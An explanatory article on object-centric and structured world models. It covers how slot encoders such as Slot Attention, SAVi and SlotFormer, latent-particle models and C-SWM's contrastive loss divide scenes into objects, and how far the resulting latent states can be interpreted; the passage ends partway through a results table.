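# Object-centric and structured world models as a route to interpretable latent states

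## What is an object-centric world model, and why might it be easier to interpret?

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to the actions of an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program. An object-centric world model makes these predictions from an internal state with one part per object, so that the numbers describing a cup are separate from the numbers describing the plate next to it. Structured world models, a slightly wider class, also represent relations between the parts. Researchers build such models partly to predict better in unfamiliar scenes, and partly because a person might be able to tell what the model represents by inspecting the parts.

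The idea of a learned predictor is older than deep learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that paired a controller with a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn to act entirely inside such a predictor.

### Two blocks on a table

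Suppose a robot arm is to the left of a red block. A blue block lies 4 cm to the right of the red one, and the task is to move the blue block to a mark 6 cm further right. The arm can do this by pushing the red block 10 cm to the right. The first 4 cm close the gap, and the last 6 cm move both blocks.

A camera above the table produces a 64-by-64-pixel image in three colours, which is 12,288 numbers. The encoder turns these into a latent state, a shorter list of numbers that should contain the positions of the arm and both blocks. The transition model takes the latent state and an action, such as "move 1 cm right", and computes the latent state one step later. Applying the model ten times, each time to its previous output, gives a rollout, which is a prediction of the whole push made before the arm moves. Errors accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's prediction, including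 any errors in it.

Some agents use rollouts to plan. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), for example, encodes the current image and an image of the goal, rolls out many candidate action sequences, and keeps the sequence whose last predicted state is closest to the encoded goal. The robot carries out the first few actions and then plans again. Other agents use rollouts to train a policy, a network that maps states to actions, so they don't need to search when they act.

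A single image is often not enough, because it doesn't show speeds and the arm may hide a block. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, therefore defines the latent state as a function of the whole history of observations and actions. Under this definition, the state must summarise more than the current observation, evolve in a way that predicts later observations, and reflect the consequences of actions. A network that only labels the blocks in a photograph fails the last two conditions.

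### One vector for everything

The best-known world models have an unstructured latent state, with no division into objects. The standard example is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) applied to more than 150 tasks with one set of settings in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. DreamerV3's state joins a memory $h_t$, which a recurrent network carries from step to step, and a code $z_t$ for the current image. At the default size of 200 million parameters, $h_t$ alone has 8,192 numbers.

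DreamerV3 learns these numbers largely by reconstructing its input. An autoencoder is an encoder that compresses an image into a code, trained together with a decoder that reconstructs the image from that code. In the variational autoencoder, which Ha and Schmidhuber used, the encoder outputs a range of plausible codes and the decoder works from one drawn at random. A penalty keeps these ranges close to a standard bell curve, so that nearby codes decode to similar images. DreamerV3 replaces the fixed bell curve with the transition model's forecast of the next code, which pushes the codes towards being predictable.

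None of this reserves any of the 8,192 numbers for the red block. The recurrent weights are split into eight groups to save computation, but every group receives input from the entire previous state. The three Dreamer versions compared in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) differ in how training ties the state to the images, but all three keep the same undivided pair $(h_t, z_t)$.

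MuZero's state is even further from anything a person would recognise. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it only to predict reward, the value of a position and the choice of move. Nothing requires the state to match the true state of the game, or to hold enough information to redraw the screen. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder during training to see what the state contained. In Go, the decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions. In the Atari game Breakout, the decoded picture lacked the ball even before any rollout, and in all three Atari games tested, the pictures got worse once rollouts passed the five steps used in training. Yet the Breakout agent averaged 359 points, against 383 without the decoder. It could hardly score that well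 without information about the ball's position, so the state probably contains that information in a form the decoder failed to extract. The ball is only a few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the decoder's error. The decoded picture alone therefore can't establish whether the state includes the ball.

Another, more general reason a single vector is hard to interpret is the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong together. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with fruit. If a network has one feature each for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and all four are active, the scene may contain a red apple and a green pear, or a green apple and a red pear. A network can avoid this ambiguity by learning a separate feature for each combination, but then its descriptions of two objects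 no longer share a format and are hard to compare. DreamerV3 evidently handles several objects, but someone inspecting its state does not know how.

The other reason is mixing, and a little algebra shows it. Let $r$ and $b$ be the horizontal positions of the red and blue blocks, and suppose the model has learned

$$u = \frac{r+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{r-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The pair $(u, v)$ holds the same information as $(r, b)$, since $r = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, and a transition model can predict equally well from either. But raising $u$ alone by 1 cm moves both blocks by about 0.7 cm. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mixing can go undetected in models whose training shapes only the statistical distribution of the state. If that distribution is a standard Gaussian, its density depends only on distance from the origin, so rotating the state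 leaves the distribution unchanged, and no test of the distribution can tell an unmixed state from a mixed one. In the paper's example, a household robot has to slide a cup while a knife stays put. If the state mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

Unstructured states can also be readable. Maes and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predict a known quantity from a latent state, on a single vector of 192 numbers from a block-pushing task. Linear probes recovered the block's location with a correlation of 0.986 and its angle with 0.902. Nonlinear probes reached 0.999 and 0.990. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) reports decoders that recover free space, depth and object layout from a single state that a navigation model predicted 0.4 seconds ahead.

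Dividing the state is not needed to preserve the information, so the case for it has to be narrower. A probe needs labelled examples of a quantity that somebody already thought to look for, and its success does not show whether the transition model uses that quantity. In the two-block case, a linear probe would recover $r$ perfectly, although neither $u$ nor $v$ is a block. There are also ways to undo mixing without slots. Zheng and colleagues search for the rotation in which each variable affects as few observed quantities as possible, and prove that this recovers the individual variables if, among other conditions, no two of them affect exactly the same set. That condition fails if the observed quantities are pixels and two blocks can each slide anywhere on the table, because both blocks then affect the same pixels.

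### Slots and links

The object-centric alternative builds the division in from the start. The latent state becomes a set of vectors,

$$z_t = (z_t^1, z_t^2, \dots, z_t^K),$$

and each vector is a slot, meant to describe one object. In the example there would be a slot for the arm, one for the red block and one for the blue, and in practice often another for the table. The network that produces them is a slot encoder. It has done its job, called binding, when all the information about the red block is in one slot and no other object's information is there with it. Information about one object in another's slot is leakage.

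Slots normally share a format because the same network weights process all of them. If the third number in the red block's slot encodes its horizontal position, the third number in the blue block's slot should encode the blue block's horizontal position. The order of the slots is usually arbitrary. In ObjectZero, an agent that combines slots with tree search, the slot encoder returns an unordered set. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes starting each step's encoding from the previous step's slots, so that the red block stays in the same slot. A person reading the slots still has to work out which slot holds which object in every new episode.

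Slots need a way to exchange information, and most current models use attention for this. From each receiving vector the network computes a query, and from each source vector a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more weight that source gets, and the receiver takes in the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1.$$

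Slot Attention, the slot encoder from which many later ones derive, changes the attention weighting so that slots compete for parts of the image. A transformer stacks layers of attention, each followed by a small network that processes every vector separately. It can take a set of slots as input as well as a sequence of words. SlotFormer uses a transformer as its transition model, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) places it among the standard object-centric designs.

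A graph neural network makes the pairs explicit. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, use this form:

$$e^{(i,j)} = f_{\text{edge}}(z^i, z^j), \qquad \Delta z^j = f_{\text{node}}\Big(z^j, a^j, \sum_{i \neq j} e^{(i,j)}\Big).$$

The edge function computes a message for every ordered pair of objects. The node function adds up the messages arriving at object $j$, combines the sum with the object's slot and any action $a^j$ applied to the object, and outputs the change in that slot. Three slots produce six messages, and the number grows with the square of the number of slots. While the blocks are apart, the red-to-blue message should leave the blue slot unchanged. When they touch, it should change the blue slot to reflect the push. The same two functions are used for every pair, so what the network learns from red hitting blue also applies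 to blue hitting red.

This is what people mean when they say such a model has readable links. But the network computes all six messages at every step, so someone still has to determine which ones make a difference.

### Three claims in the word "interpretable"

People who call this model interpretable may mean that each slot corresponds to a true object, that changing a slot affects only that object, or that the slots explain what the agent does. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

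Correspondence is the claim that the red block's slot describes all of the red block and nothing else. Testing it requires the blocks' true positions, which can come from a simulator or labelled images. One can then try to predict each block's position from each slot. The red block's slot should predict the red block's position but not the blue block's. The blocks must be placed independently for this test, because when they touch, the position of one helps predict the position of the other, and a slot that describes only the red block would seem to describe the blue one too.

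The claim about isolated effects can be tested by intervention. A researcher edits the red slot so that the block sits 3 cm nearer the edge of the camera's view, decodes the state, and checks that nothing else in the picture moved. Over a rollout, though, other objects may need to move differently. If the edited red block now slides past the blue one instead of hitting it, the blue block's future should change, so the rollout should be compared with what the simulator does after the same edit. A model can pass the correspondence test and still fail this one. Kim points to the standard result in causal inference that a model trained only to predict observed transitions may learn which events go together without learning what would happen under a different action. If the blue block moved in every training video in which the red one did, a transition model could learn to move the blue block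 without contact, however cleanly its slots separated the two.

The third claim is that an agent's decisions can be traced to slots, for instance that the arm swung wide because of the blue block. However, the policy is a further network that takes the slots as input, and it can mix them in its first layer, after which their information is no longer separate. A suitable test removes or alters the blue block's slot and checks whether the chosen action changes as it would if the real block were taken away. Passing this test does not guarantee the other two properties, because a decision might depend on exactly one slot that holds half of each block.

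### From object files to current models

Psychologists had a similar idea decades earlier. *The reviewing of object files* (Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs, 1992) develops the theory that the visual system opens a temporary record for each object, which holds the object's features and is updated as it moves. People recognise a letter faster when it reappears on the same object than on a different one, and this effect, called the preview benefit, supports the theory. Greff and colleagues also cite work on infants, who at five months appear to understand that a hidden object continues to exist. They wanted slots in neural networks so that the networks could generalise by reusing knowledge about known objects in new combinations, and readability was at most a side benefit.

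In machine learning, Peter Battaglia and colleagues introduced interaction networks in 2016. These networks predicted physical motion with one learned function for objects and another for their relations, but they had to be given the list of objects. Other models learned to find the objects, and Greff and colleagues list one with slots from as early as 2011. Attend, Infer, Repeat (2016) picked out objects one after another, while Neural Expectation-Maximization (2017) and IODINE (2019) filled several identical slots in parallel. Kipf and colleagues then combined learned slots with a graph neural network in a world model that does not reconstruct the image.

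Object-centric models fall into several families. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reviews slot encoders including SAVi, which uses motion cues to keep slots steady across video frames, SLATE and STEVE, which pair slots with transformer decoders, and Slot Contrast, which trains each slot to match itself over time. Deep Latent Particles replaces slots with many small particles and represents each particle's position separately from its appearance. Causal-JEPA, which Kim classes with the causal models, intervenes on individual objects' representations during training. FOCUS and SOLD bring object-centric states into world models for robots. Other robot systems that *OCRA* (2026) surveys, such as GROOT and VIOLA, don't have to discover objects because a separate segmentation or detection program marks them out first.

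## How does a model divide an image into objects without labels?

Most slot encoders are trained as part of an autoencoder, together with a decoder that reconstructs the image from the slots. No labels mark where one object ends and the next begins. If the slots end up holding objects, it is because the design of the encoder and decoder makes splitting the image by object an easy way to reconstruct it.

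Two models from 2019 showed that a network can learn to divide images into objects without labels. *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) handles one region at a time: one network marks out a region, another encodes and redraws it, and the first then moves on to the rest of the image. IODINE, introduced in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Kaufman and colleagues, 2019), fills all the slots together. It starts from a guess, draws the image that the guess implies, and uses the errors to correct every slot, repeating this several times. Redrawing the image each time is slow. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) kept IODINE's decoder and loss but moved the repetition into the encoder, where correcting the slots takes only a round of attention. On eight GPUs, Slot Attention took about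 24 hours to train on CLEVR6, a set of rendered images with up to six simple solids, compared with about seven days for IODINE.

### Slot Attention step by step

In the example with the robot arm and the two blocks, a convolutional network first turns the camera image into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each location on a grid. Each vector encodes its location and what the image looks like around it. If the grid has one location for each pixel of the 64-by-64 image, $N$ is 4,096.

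The slots start as random numbers. The model draws all $K$ of them from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ it learns:

$$s_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \operatorname{diag}(\sigma)), \qquad j = 1, \dots, K.$$

The slots start from random values because they all pass through the same weights, so two slots that started identical would stay identical. Because these values all come from one distribution, no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object, and a user can add slots after training if a scene has more objects than usual.

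Each slot then gets a score at each location. The score compares the location's key $k(x_i)$ with the slot's query $q(s_j)$, both of length $D$. A softmax turns the scores into shares:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the shares at each location add up to one and the slots compete for that location. Suppose that at some location on the red block, three slots have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first slot's score rises to 4, its share rises to 0.94 and the others fall to 0.05 and 0.02, although their own scores haven't changed. In ordinary attention the sum would run over locations, and all three slots could concentrate on the red block without reducing one another's shares. When Locatello and colleagues tried that version,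 performance dropped sharply.

Next, each slot takes an average of the features at all locations, weighted by its shares:

$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} A_{lj}} \, v(x_i),$$

where $v$ is another learned linear map. Dividing by the slot's total share makes this a mean instead of a sum. With a sum, a slot covering the whole tabletop would receive a far larger update than a slot covering one block. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much old content to keep, then merges the average into the slot:

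$$s_j \leftarrow \operatorname{GRU}(s_j, u_j).$$

The model then repeats the scoring step with the updated slots. A slot that happened to start a little closer to the red block's features now matches them better, so it gets a larger share of the block. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. In their pictures, single slots still cover parts of several objects after the first round but specialise in individual objects by the second.

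The decoder draws each slot separately. It copies the slot's vector to every position of an image-sized grid, adds the coordinates, and runs a convolutional network over the result. For each pixel $p$ this gives a colour $c_{pj}$ and a mask value, and a softmax across slots makes the mask values $m_{pj}$ add up to one. The finished image is the sum of the masked drawings, and the loss is its average squared difference from the real image $y$:

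$$\hat{y}_p = \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_{pj} \, c_{pj}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \lVert y_p - \hat{y}_p \rVert^2.$$

Ideally, the red block's slot is decoded into a red square and a mask with values near one on the block and near zero elsewhere. The slots' outputs stay separate until the final sum, so a person can inspect each slot's contribution separately.

### Scoring the division

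Researchers usually judge a division by comparing the masks with labelled outlines, which they use only for testing. The most common score is the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), which measures how often two pixels of the same object are in the same slot, corrected for chance.

Take six pixels, three from object $a$ and three from object $b$, so that the true labels are $aaabbb$. The model assigns them to slots $111122$, which means that slot 1 has taken one pixel of $b$. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 lie within one object, 7 lie within one slot, and 4 do both. If the slots kept their sizes but fell on pixels at random, one would expect $6 \times 7 / 15 = 2.8$ pairs to do both. The index measures how far the real count exceeds this, relative to a maximum that is the average of 6 and 7:

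$$\text{ARI} = \frac{4 - 2.8}{6.5 - 2.8} \approx 0.32.$$

A perfect division scores 1 and a random one about 0. One wrong pixel lowers the score a lot here because there are only six. "Foreground" in the name means that the calculation excludes every pixel outside the labelled objects.

Mean best overlap (mBO) matches each labelled object with the slot mask that fits it best, then averages the fits. The fit is the number of pixels the object and mask share, divided by the number covered by at least one of them. For $a$, the best mask is slot 1, with 3 shared pixels out of 4. For $b$, it is slot 2, with 2 out of 3. The mBO is therefore 0.71.

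Now add six background pixels to the scene.

| How the slots divide the scene | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 has $a$, slot 2 has $b$, slot 3 has the background | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slot 1 also has one pixel of $b$, slot 3 has the background | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Slot 1 has $a$ and half the background, slot 2 has $b$ and the other half | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Slot 1 has both $a$ and $b$, slot 3 has the background | 0.00 | 0.50 |

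Slots that spill into the background still get a perfect FG-ARI score. mBO penalises the spill, but a slot that has merged two objects gets the same mBO score of 0.50. Merging is a much worse fault for anyone who wants to interpret the slots. Using both scores is more useful than using either alone.

In practice, the background often spills across slots. Locatello and colleagues observed that Slot Attention typically spread the plain background of CLEVR6 images across all its slots. This did not lower its 2020 FG-ARI score of 0.988, which was level with IODINE's and slightly above MONet's 0.962, because FG-ARI measures only how well a model separates foreground objects.

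Both scores also measure only the masks. A mask shows which part of the image a slot reconstructs, but the slot's vector may contain information that the mask doesn't show, such as the position of a neighbouring block. Greff and colleagues tested IODINE's vectors by training a single-layer network to predict each object's colour, shape, size and position from its slot. The predictions were accurate, so a slot does describe its own object, but this result doesn't show whether it also describes a neighbour.

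There is some evidence that agents plan better when these scores are higher. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) took one slot encoder at several stages of its training and paired each version with the same kind of transition model, trained separately for each, and the same planner. On a block-pushing task, planning success rose with both FG-ARI (a correlation of 0.96) and mBO (0.94). Other properties of the encoder presumably improved over the same stages, so better masks may not be the only cause. On a second task, with a cube in a three-dimensional scene, the benefit levelled off early. The scores are also less informative when the objects that matter for the task are small.

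### Why slots settle on objects, and why they need not

Competition explains why slots take different regions, but those regions could also be the left and right halves of the table. Limited capacity explains why they are objects instead. To draw the red block, a slot needs to store one colour, one size and one position. A slot responsible for half of the red block and half of the blue one has to fit two of each into the same few numbers. The decoder, which uses the same weights for every slot, would also have to learn to draw every mixed pair of halves instead of just blocks.

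Burgess and colleagues tested this argument. They took MONet's encoder and decoder, removed the network that chooses regions, and supplied the regions directly. The images showed a simple room with up to three objects. Given the true outlines of the objects, walls, floor and sky, the model redrew the images much more accurately than when it had to encode each image in one piece. Given outlines from a different image, it did worse than with no division. So a network of limited size reduces its loss by dividing a scene along the boundaries of its objects and surfaces, not by dividing it arbitrarily. By the same reasoning, the pressure to divide should weaken as slots get larger, because dividing a scene that fits in one slot does little to reduce the loss.

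The training loss encourages a model to divide an image by object but doesn't require it. The loss measures only the difference between the original image and the redrawn one, so any division that redraws the image equally well gets the same loss. Locatello and colleagues state that Slot Attention doesn't distinguish between grouping pixels by object, by colour or by region. Among five of their training runs that differed only in their random starting weights, one put the background in its own slot, while the typical outcome was to spread it over all the slots.

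Training can also fail to find the better division. On Tetrominoes, a dataset of Tetris-like pieces, one of five runs cut the images into stripes. That run had a much higher loss than the others, which made it easy to spot, and Locatello and colleagues left it out of the reported average. It is harder to tell whether a model has spread the background across several masks, because doing so does no harm to the redrawn image. Someone has to look at the masks to find out.

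The division also depends on appearance. Slot Attention had an FG-ARI of 0.913 on Multi-dSprites, a set of flat coloured shapes that may overlap, but 0.694 on a version with white shapes on black. Removing colour from CLEVR6 made almost no difference (0.985), perhaps because the shading on solid objects still marks their edges. If both blocks on the table were the same flat white and touching, a single image would contain little to separate them. Motion would separate them, which is one reason to train on video. Guaranteeing that each slot matches a true object requires further assumptions about the scene and the model.

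The competitive mechanism still contributes much to performance. A plain network that mapped the image features straight to a list of slots, with the same decoder and loss, scored only 0.604 on CLEVR6. Slot Attention resembles k-means, a clustering method that alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. When Locatello and colleagues removed the learned projections and the recurrent update, leaving little more than a soft form of k-means, the score was 0.755. Most of the ability to find simple solids therefore comes from clustering good features, and the rest comes from learning how to compare and update the slots.

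### Carrying slots through a video

A world model needs the red block to stay in the same slot from one frame to the next. Running Slot Attention afresh on each frame gives no such continuity, because the random start can put the block in slot 2 now and slot 5 a moment later. Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, solved this with SAVi, which alternates two steps:

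$$\hat{S}_t = \text{Correct}(S_t, x_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = \text{Predict}(\hat{S}_t).$$

The corrector applies Slot Attention to the features $x_t$ of the current frame. The predictor is a transformer in which the slots exchange information. Its output replaces the random initial slots for the next frame. The red block's slot therefore starts each new frame already resembling the red block, so it tends to be assigned the same block again.

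For video, FG-ARI treats all the frames as one large image, so the score drops if a slot switches objects partway through. On CATER, a dataset of simple moving solids, Slot Attention run separately on each frame scored 0.073, and SAVi scored 0.928.

SAVi did much worse on MOVi++, which has scanned household objects in front of photographs. When the model was trained to reconstruct the frames, its slots settled on fixed patches or stripes of the image instead of objects. Kipf and colleagues overcame this by training it to predict optical flow, a map of how each pixel moves between frames, and giving it a hint about each object in the first frame. With just a point at each object's centre as the hint, SAVi reached an FG-ARI of 0.783. The hints are a light form of labelling, however, so this method doesn't work entirely without labels. They also affect what counts as an object. SAVi tracked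 a pair of toy fists in one slot when given one box around both, and in two slots when given two boxes. It could still lose or swap objects under heavy occlusion.

SAVi's predictor only has to look one frame ahead before the next image corrects it. Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), in *SlotFormer*, built a transition model that can go on without new images. SlotFormer first trains a slot encoder such as SAVi and then freezes it. A transformer takes the slots from the last several frames, all at once, and outputs the slots for the next frame:

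$$\hat{S}_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(S_{t-T+1}, \dots, S_t).$$

The model then adds the prediction to its input, drops the oldest frame and repeats. Each slot carries a code for its time step but none for its place in the list, so the order of the slots has no meaning. A direct connection from each slot to its own prediction keeps an object, such as a red block, in the same place in the list throughout a rollout.

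SlotFormer's loss compares predicted slots with the slots that the encoder extracts from the real future frames. With SAVi as the encoder, it also compares the decoded pictures with the real frames. Removing this picture term made the predicted frames noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues found that the term helps preserve colour and shape but has little effect on motion. It matters more that, during training, SlotFormer predicts from its own earlier predictions, including their errors, as it must in a real rollout. When it was trained to predict from correct slots instead, its error on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, rose from 0.080 to 0.106.

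SlotFormer (2022) produced rollouts that were useful for some tasks. On CLEVRER, a set of videos with questions about collisions, feeding the predicted slots to a question-answering model raised its accuracy on questions about the future from 87.3% to 93.3%. The gain was small on PHYRE, a set of physical puzzles solved by placing a ball. SlotFormer's planning score was 82.0, against 80.7 for a version that judged each placement from the first frame alone.

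The same experiments include a clear case where FG-ARI is misleading. Wu and colleagues compared SlotFormer with SAVi-dyn, which joins SAVi to a different predictor. SAVi-dyn had a slightly higher FG-ARI on CLEVRER (0.643 against 0.630), but its predictions were blurry and its object masks spread over much of the background. On an overlap-based score, which counts those extra pixels as errors, SAVi-dyn had 0.183 and SlotFormer 0.298.

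*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) still uses the two-stage recipe. It trains a predictor on slots from a frozen encoder, either SAVi or VideoSAUR (which builds its slots from pretrained image features). Because the encoder is frozen, the predictor inherits any binding errors the encoder makes. On the block-pushing task, Nazirjonov and colleagues found that VideoSAUR broke single objects into pieces and mixed them with the background.

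### Particles with explicit positions

Even a slot that captures exactly one object is a list of unlabelled numbers, and someone has to find out which of them encode position. *Unsupervised Image Representation Learning with Deep Latent Particles* (Daniel and Tamar, 2022) introduces an architecture that makes position explicit. It represents an image as a set of particles, each with two coordinates and a short vector of appearance features. The encoder chooses the coordinates first, then crops a small square of the image around them and encodes that crop as the appearance features.

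Something has to stop the coordinates from becoming two more arbitrary numbers. Daniel and Tamar use a second network that looks at each patch of the image and proposes one point of interest. The encoder's points $S_1$ and the proposals $S_2$ differ in number and have no fixed order, so the loss matches each point with its nearest counterpart in the other set:

$$d(S_1, S_2) = \sum_{x \in S_1} \min_{y \in S_2} \text{KL}(x \,\|\, y) + \sum_{y \in S_2} \min_{x \in S_1} \text{KL}(x \,\|\, y).$$

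KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It applies here because each point is a small Gaussian. In a model trained on photographs of faces, moving the particle on the nose changed only the region around the nose.

A second version, *DDLP* (2023), gave each particle more attributes. Each particle now has a position (two numbers), the width and height of a box (two), a depth that determines which particle is in front (one), a transparency (one), and appearance features. A person could read off where the red block is, how large it is and whether the arm covers it, without training a probe.

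The newest work in this line, *Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026), is a world model that adds a learned code to each particle. The code represents whatever changes the particle between one frame and the next, such as a push from a robot arm. As in earlier work, a separate particle represents the background, so the background doesn't have to share particles with objects. The decoder draws each foreground particle as a small patch, pastes the patches at their positions in order of depth, and fills the rest from the background particle. A transformer predicts each particle's next state from the particles so far and their codes. On real robot video from the Sketchy dataset, the model's LPIPS error was 0.070, against 0.275 for PlaySlot, a slot-based model, and 0.113 for a similar network that used a plain grid of image patches. On BAIR, another robot dataset, the errors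 were nearly equal, at 0.063 for the grid and 0.062 for the particles. PlaySlot uses a single code for everything that changes between two frames, so its poor result isn't only due to slots. The particle model still depends on nearly stationary cameras and recurring kinds of scene.

A particle can have explicit attributes without representing an object. *Latent Particle World Models* keeps one particle for each patch of the image and lets it move only within a region around that patch. This removes the need to track particles, but a block pushed all the way across the table would presumably pass from one particle to another. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026), which uses the earlier particles, warns that a particle may not represent an object and that one object may need several. Using more particles makes it more likely that everything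 important is covered, but requires more computation.

The labels on the attributes can also be misleading. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) tracked the particle for an object that a robot arm was about to grasp, over 39 contacts. The particle's position, size and appearance values began to shift up to ten frames before the arm touched the object, when the object should not yet have changed. Someone who read the position value literally would have concluded that the object had already moved.

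## Can objects be learned by predicting what changes instead of redrawing the image?

Most slot encoders learn by redrawing an image, so a large object counts for more in training than a small one. Suppose a game screen has 50 by 50 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and a white bullet covers two pixels of a black background. A model that leaves out the bullet adds 2 to its total squared error. A model that draws the bullet but gets every other pixel wrong by 0.03, too little for anyone to notice, adds about 2.25. Training therefore tends to fix the background before it adds the bullet, even if the bullet is about to end the game. The model also uses up capacity redrawing a detailed background that never changes, which doesn't help it predict what happens next.

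One remedy is to adjust the pixel loss. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) stopped training their network on a pixel once it gave the correct colour a probability of about 97%. They found this clipping crucial and suspected that it let training concentrate on small things such as the ball in Pong. But pixels of flickering scenery that stay hard to predict still count as much as those of the ball.

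Kipf and colleagues removed the decoder. Their contrastively trained structured world model (C-SWM) predicts the next latent state, and its loss compares that prediction with the encoding of the actual next image.

### From image to slots to prediction

C-SWM's object extractor is a convolutional network whose last layer outputs $K$ maps, one per slot, with values between 0 and 1. In 2D shapes, the simplest test environment, five differently coloured shapes sit on a 5-by-5 grid. Here $K$ is 5 and each map has 25 values, one per grid position. A map that has learned to respond to the green square has a value near 1 at the square's position and values near 0 elsewhere.

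A small encoder network with two hidden layers of 512 units then turns each map into a slot, using the same weights for every map. For 2D shapes, it outputs two numbers that describe where the object is. The map determines which object the slot describes, so slot 3 holds the green square in every episode, whereas the order of the slots in standard Slot Attention is arbitrary.

The transition model is the graph neural network introduced earlier, with one round of messages. C-SWM adds the change that this network computes for slot $k$ to the slot's current value:

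$$\hat{z}_{t+1}^k = z_t^k + \Delta z_t^k.$$

The action input for slot $k$ has four numbers, one each for up, down, left and right. They are all 0 unless the agent moves object $k$, in which case the number for that direction is 1. Because the update is a sum, "move right" can be the same short shift wherever the object is. However, an object on this grid stays put if something already occupies its target position, so its slot needs the messages to provide information about its neighbours.

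### The loss for two blocks

Kipf and colleagues adapted their loss from TransE, a method that represents the entries of a knowledge base as vectors. For the fact "Paris is the capital of France", TransE learns vectors such that Paris plus "capital of" lands near France. In C-SWM, the current state plus the predicted change should land near the next state. The average distance between them is the energy $H$, and a second energy $\tilde{H}$ measures how far the next state is from a negative sample $\tilde{z}$, the encoding of an image drawn at random from stored experience:

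$$H = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} d(\hat{z}_{t+1}^k, z_{t+1}^k), \qquad \tilde{H} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} d(\tilde{z}^k, z_{t+1}^k),$$

$$\mathcal{L} = H + \max(0, \gamma - \tilde{H}).$$

The distance $d$ is twice the squared Euclidean distance, and the margin $\gamma$ is 1. Without the negative sample, the encoder could map every image to the same point, a failure known as collapse. The predictions would always be right, but the state would contain no information about the image.

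Take a red and a blue block. The encoder gives their true next slots as $(0.6, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, and the model predicted $(0.5, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.8)$. Each prediction is off by 0.1, so each distance is $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$, and $H$ is 0.02. The rest of the loss depends on the negative sample:

| Negative sample | Red slot | Blue slot | $\tilde{H}$ | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
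| Distant | $(-0.4, 0.2)$ | $(0.1, -0.1)$ | $(2 + 2)/2 = 2$ | 0 | 0.02 |
| Near | $(0.4, 0.2)$ | $(0.1, 0.9)$ | $(0.08 + 0)/2 = 0.04$ | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The distant sample is already beyond the margin, so training has only the small prediction errors left to correct. The near sample differs from the true state only in the position of the red block. Training can reduce the penalty from this sample by moving the two encodings of the red block further apart. The encoder has to represent where the block is to do this for many such pairs.

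Because $\tilde{H}$ averages over slots, a large enough difference in one slot can remove the penalty even if the other slots don't differ. If the red slots of two states are 1 unit apart and the blue slots are identical, $\tilde{H}$ is $(2 + 0)/2 = 1$ and the penalty is zero. For that pair of states, the encoder can avoid the penalty without representing the blue block.

C-SWM also applies the margin only to the negative sample, whereas TransE puts the whole loss inside the hinge, as $\max(0, \gamma + H - \tilde{H})$. If every coordinate in the example is multiplied by ten, $H$ becomes 2 and $\tilde{H}$ becomes 4 for the near sample. The TransE version of the loss is now zero, although the prediction is no better relative to the new scale. C-SWM's loss is 2, so it still penalizes the error. When Kipf and colleagues tried the TransE version on 2D shapes, it scored between 12.6% and 18.7%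 on ten-step predictions, depending on the margin, compared with 99.9% for C-SWM's loss.

### Shapes, blocks and planets

These percentages are Hits at Rank 1, the share of rollouts whose predicted state is closer to the encoding of the true final image than any other test image's encoding is. Kipf and colleagues collected training data by moving objects at random for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The grid allows about 6.4 million arrangements, so few test sequences could repeat training sequences.

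| Model on 2D shapes, Hits at Rank 1 (%) | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SWM | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| No messages between slots | 99.9 | 97.4 | 89.7 |
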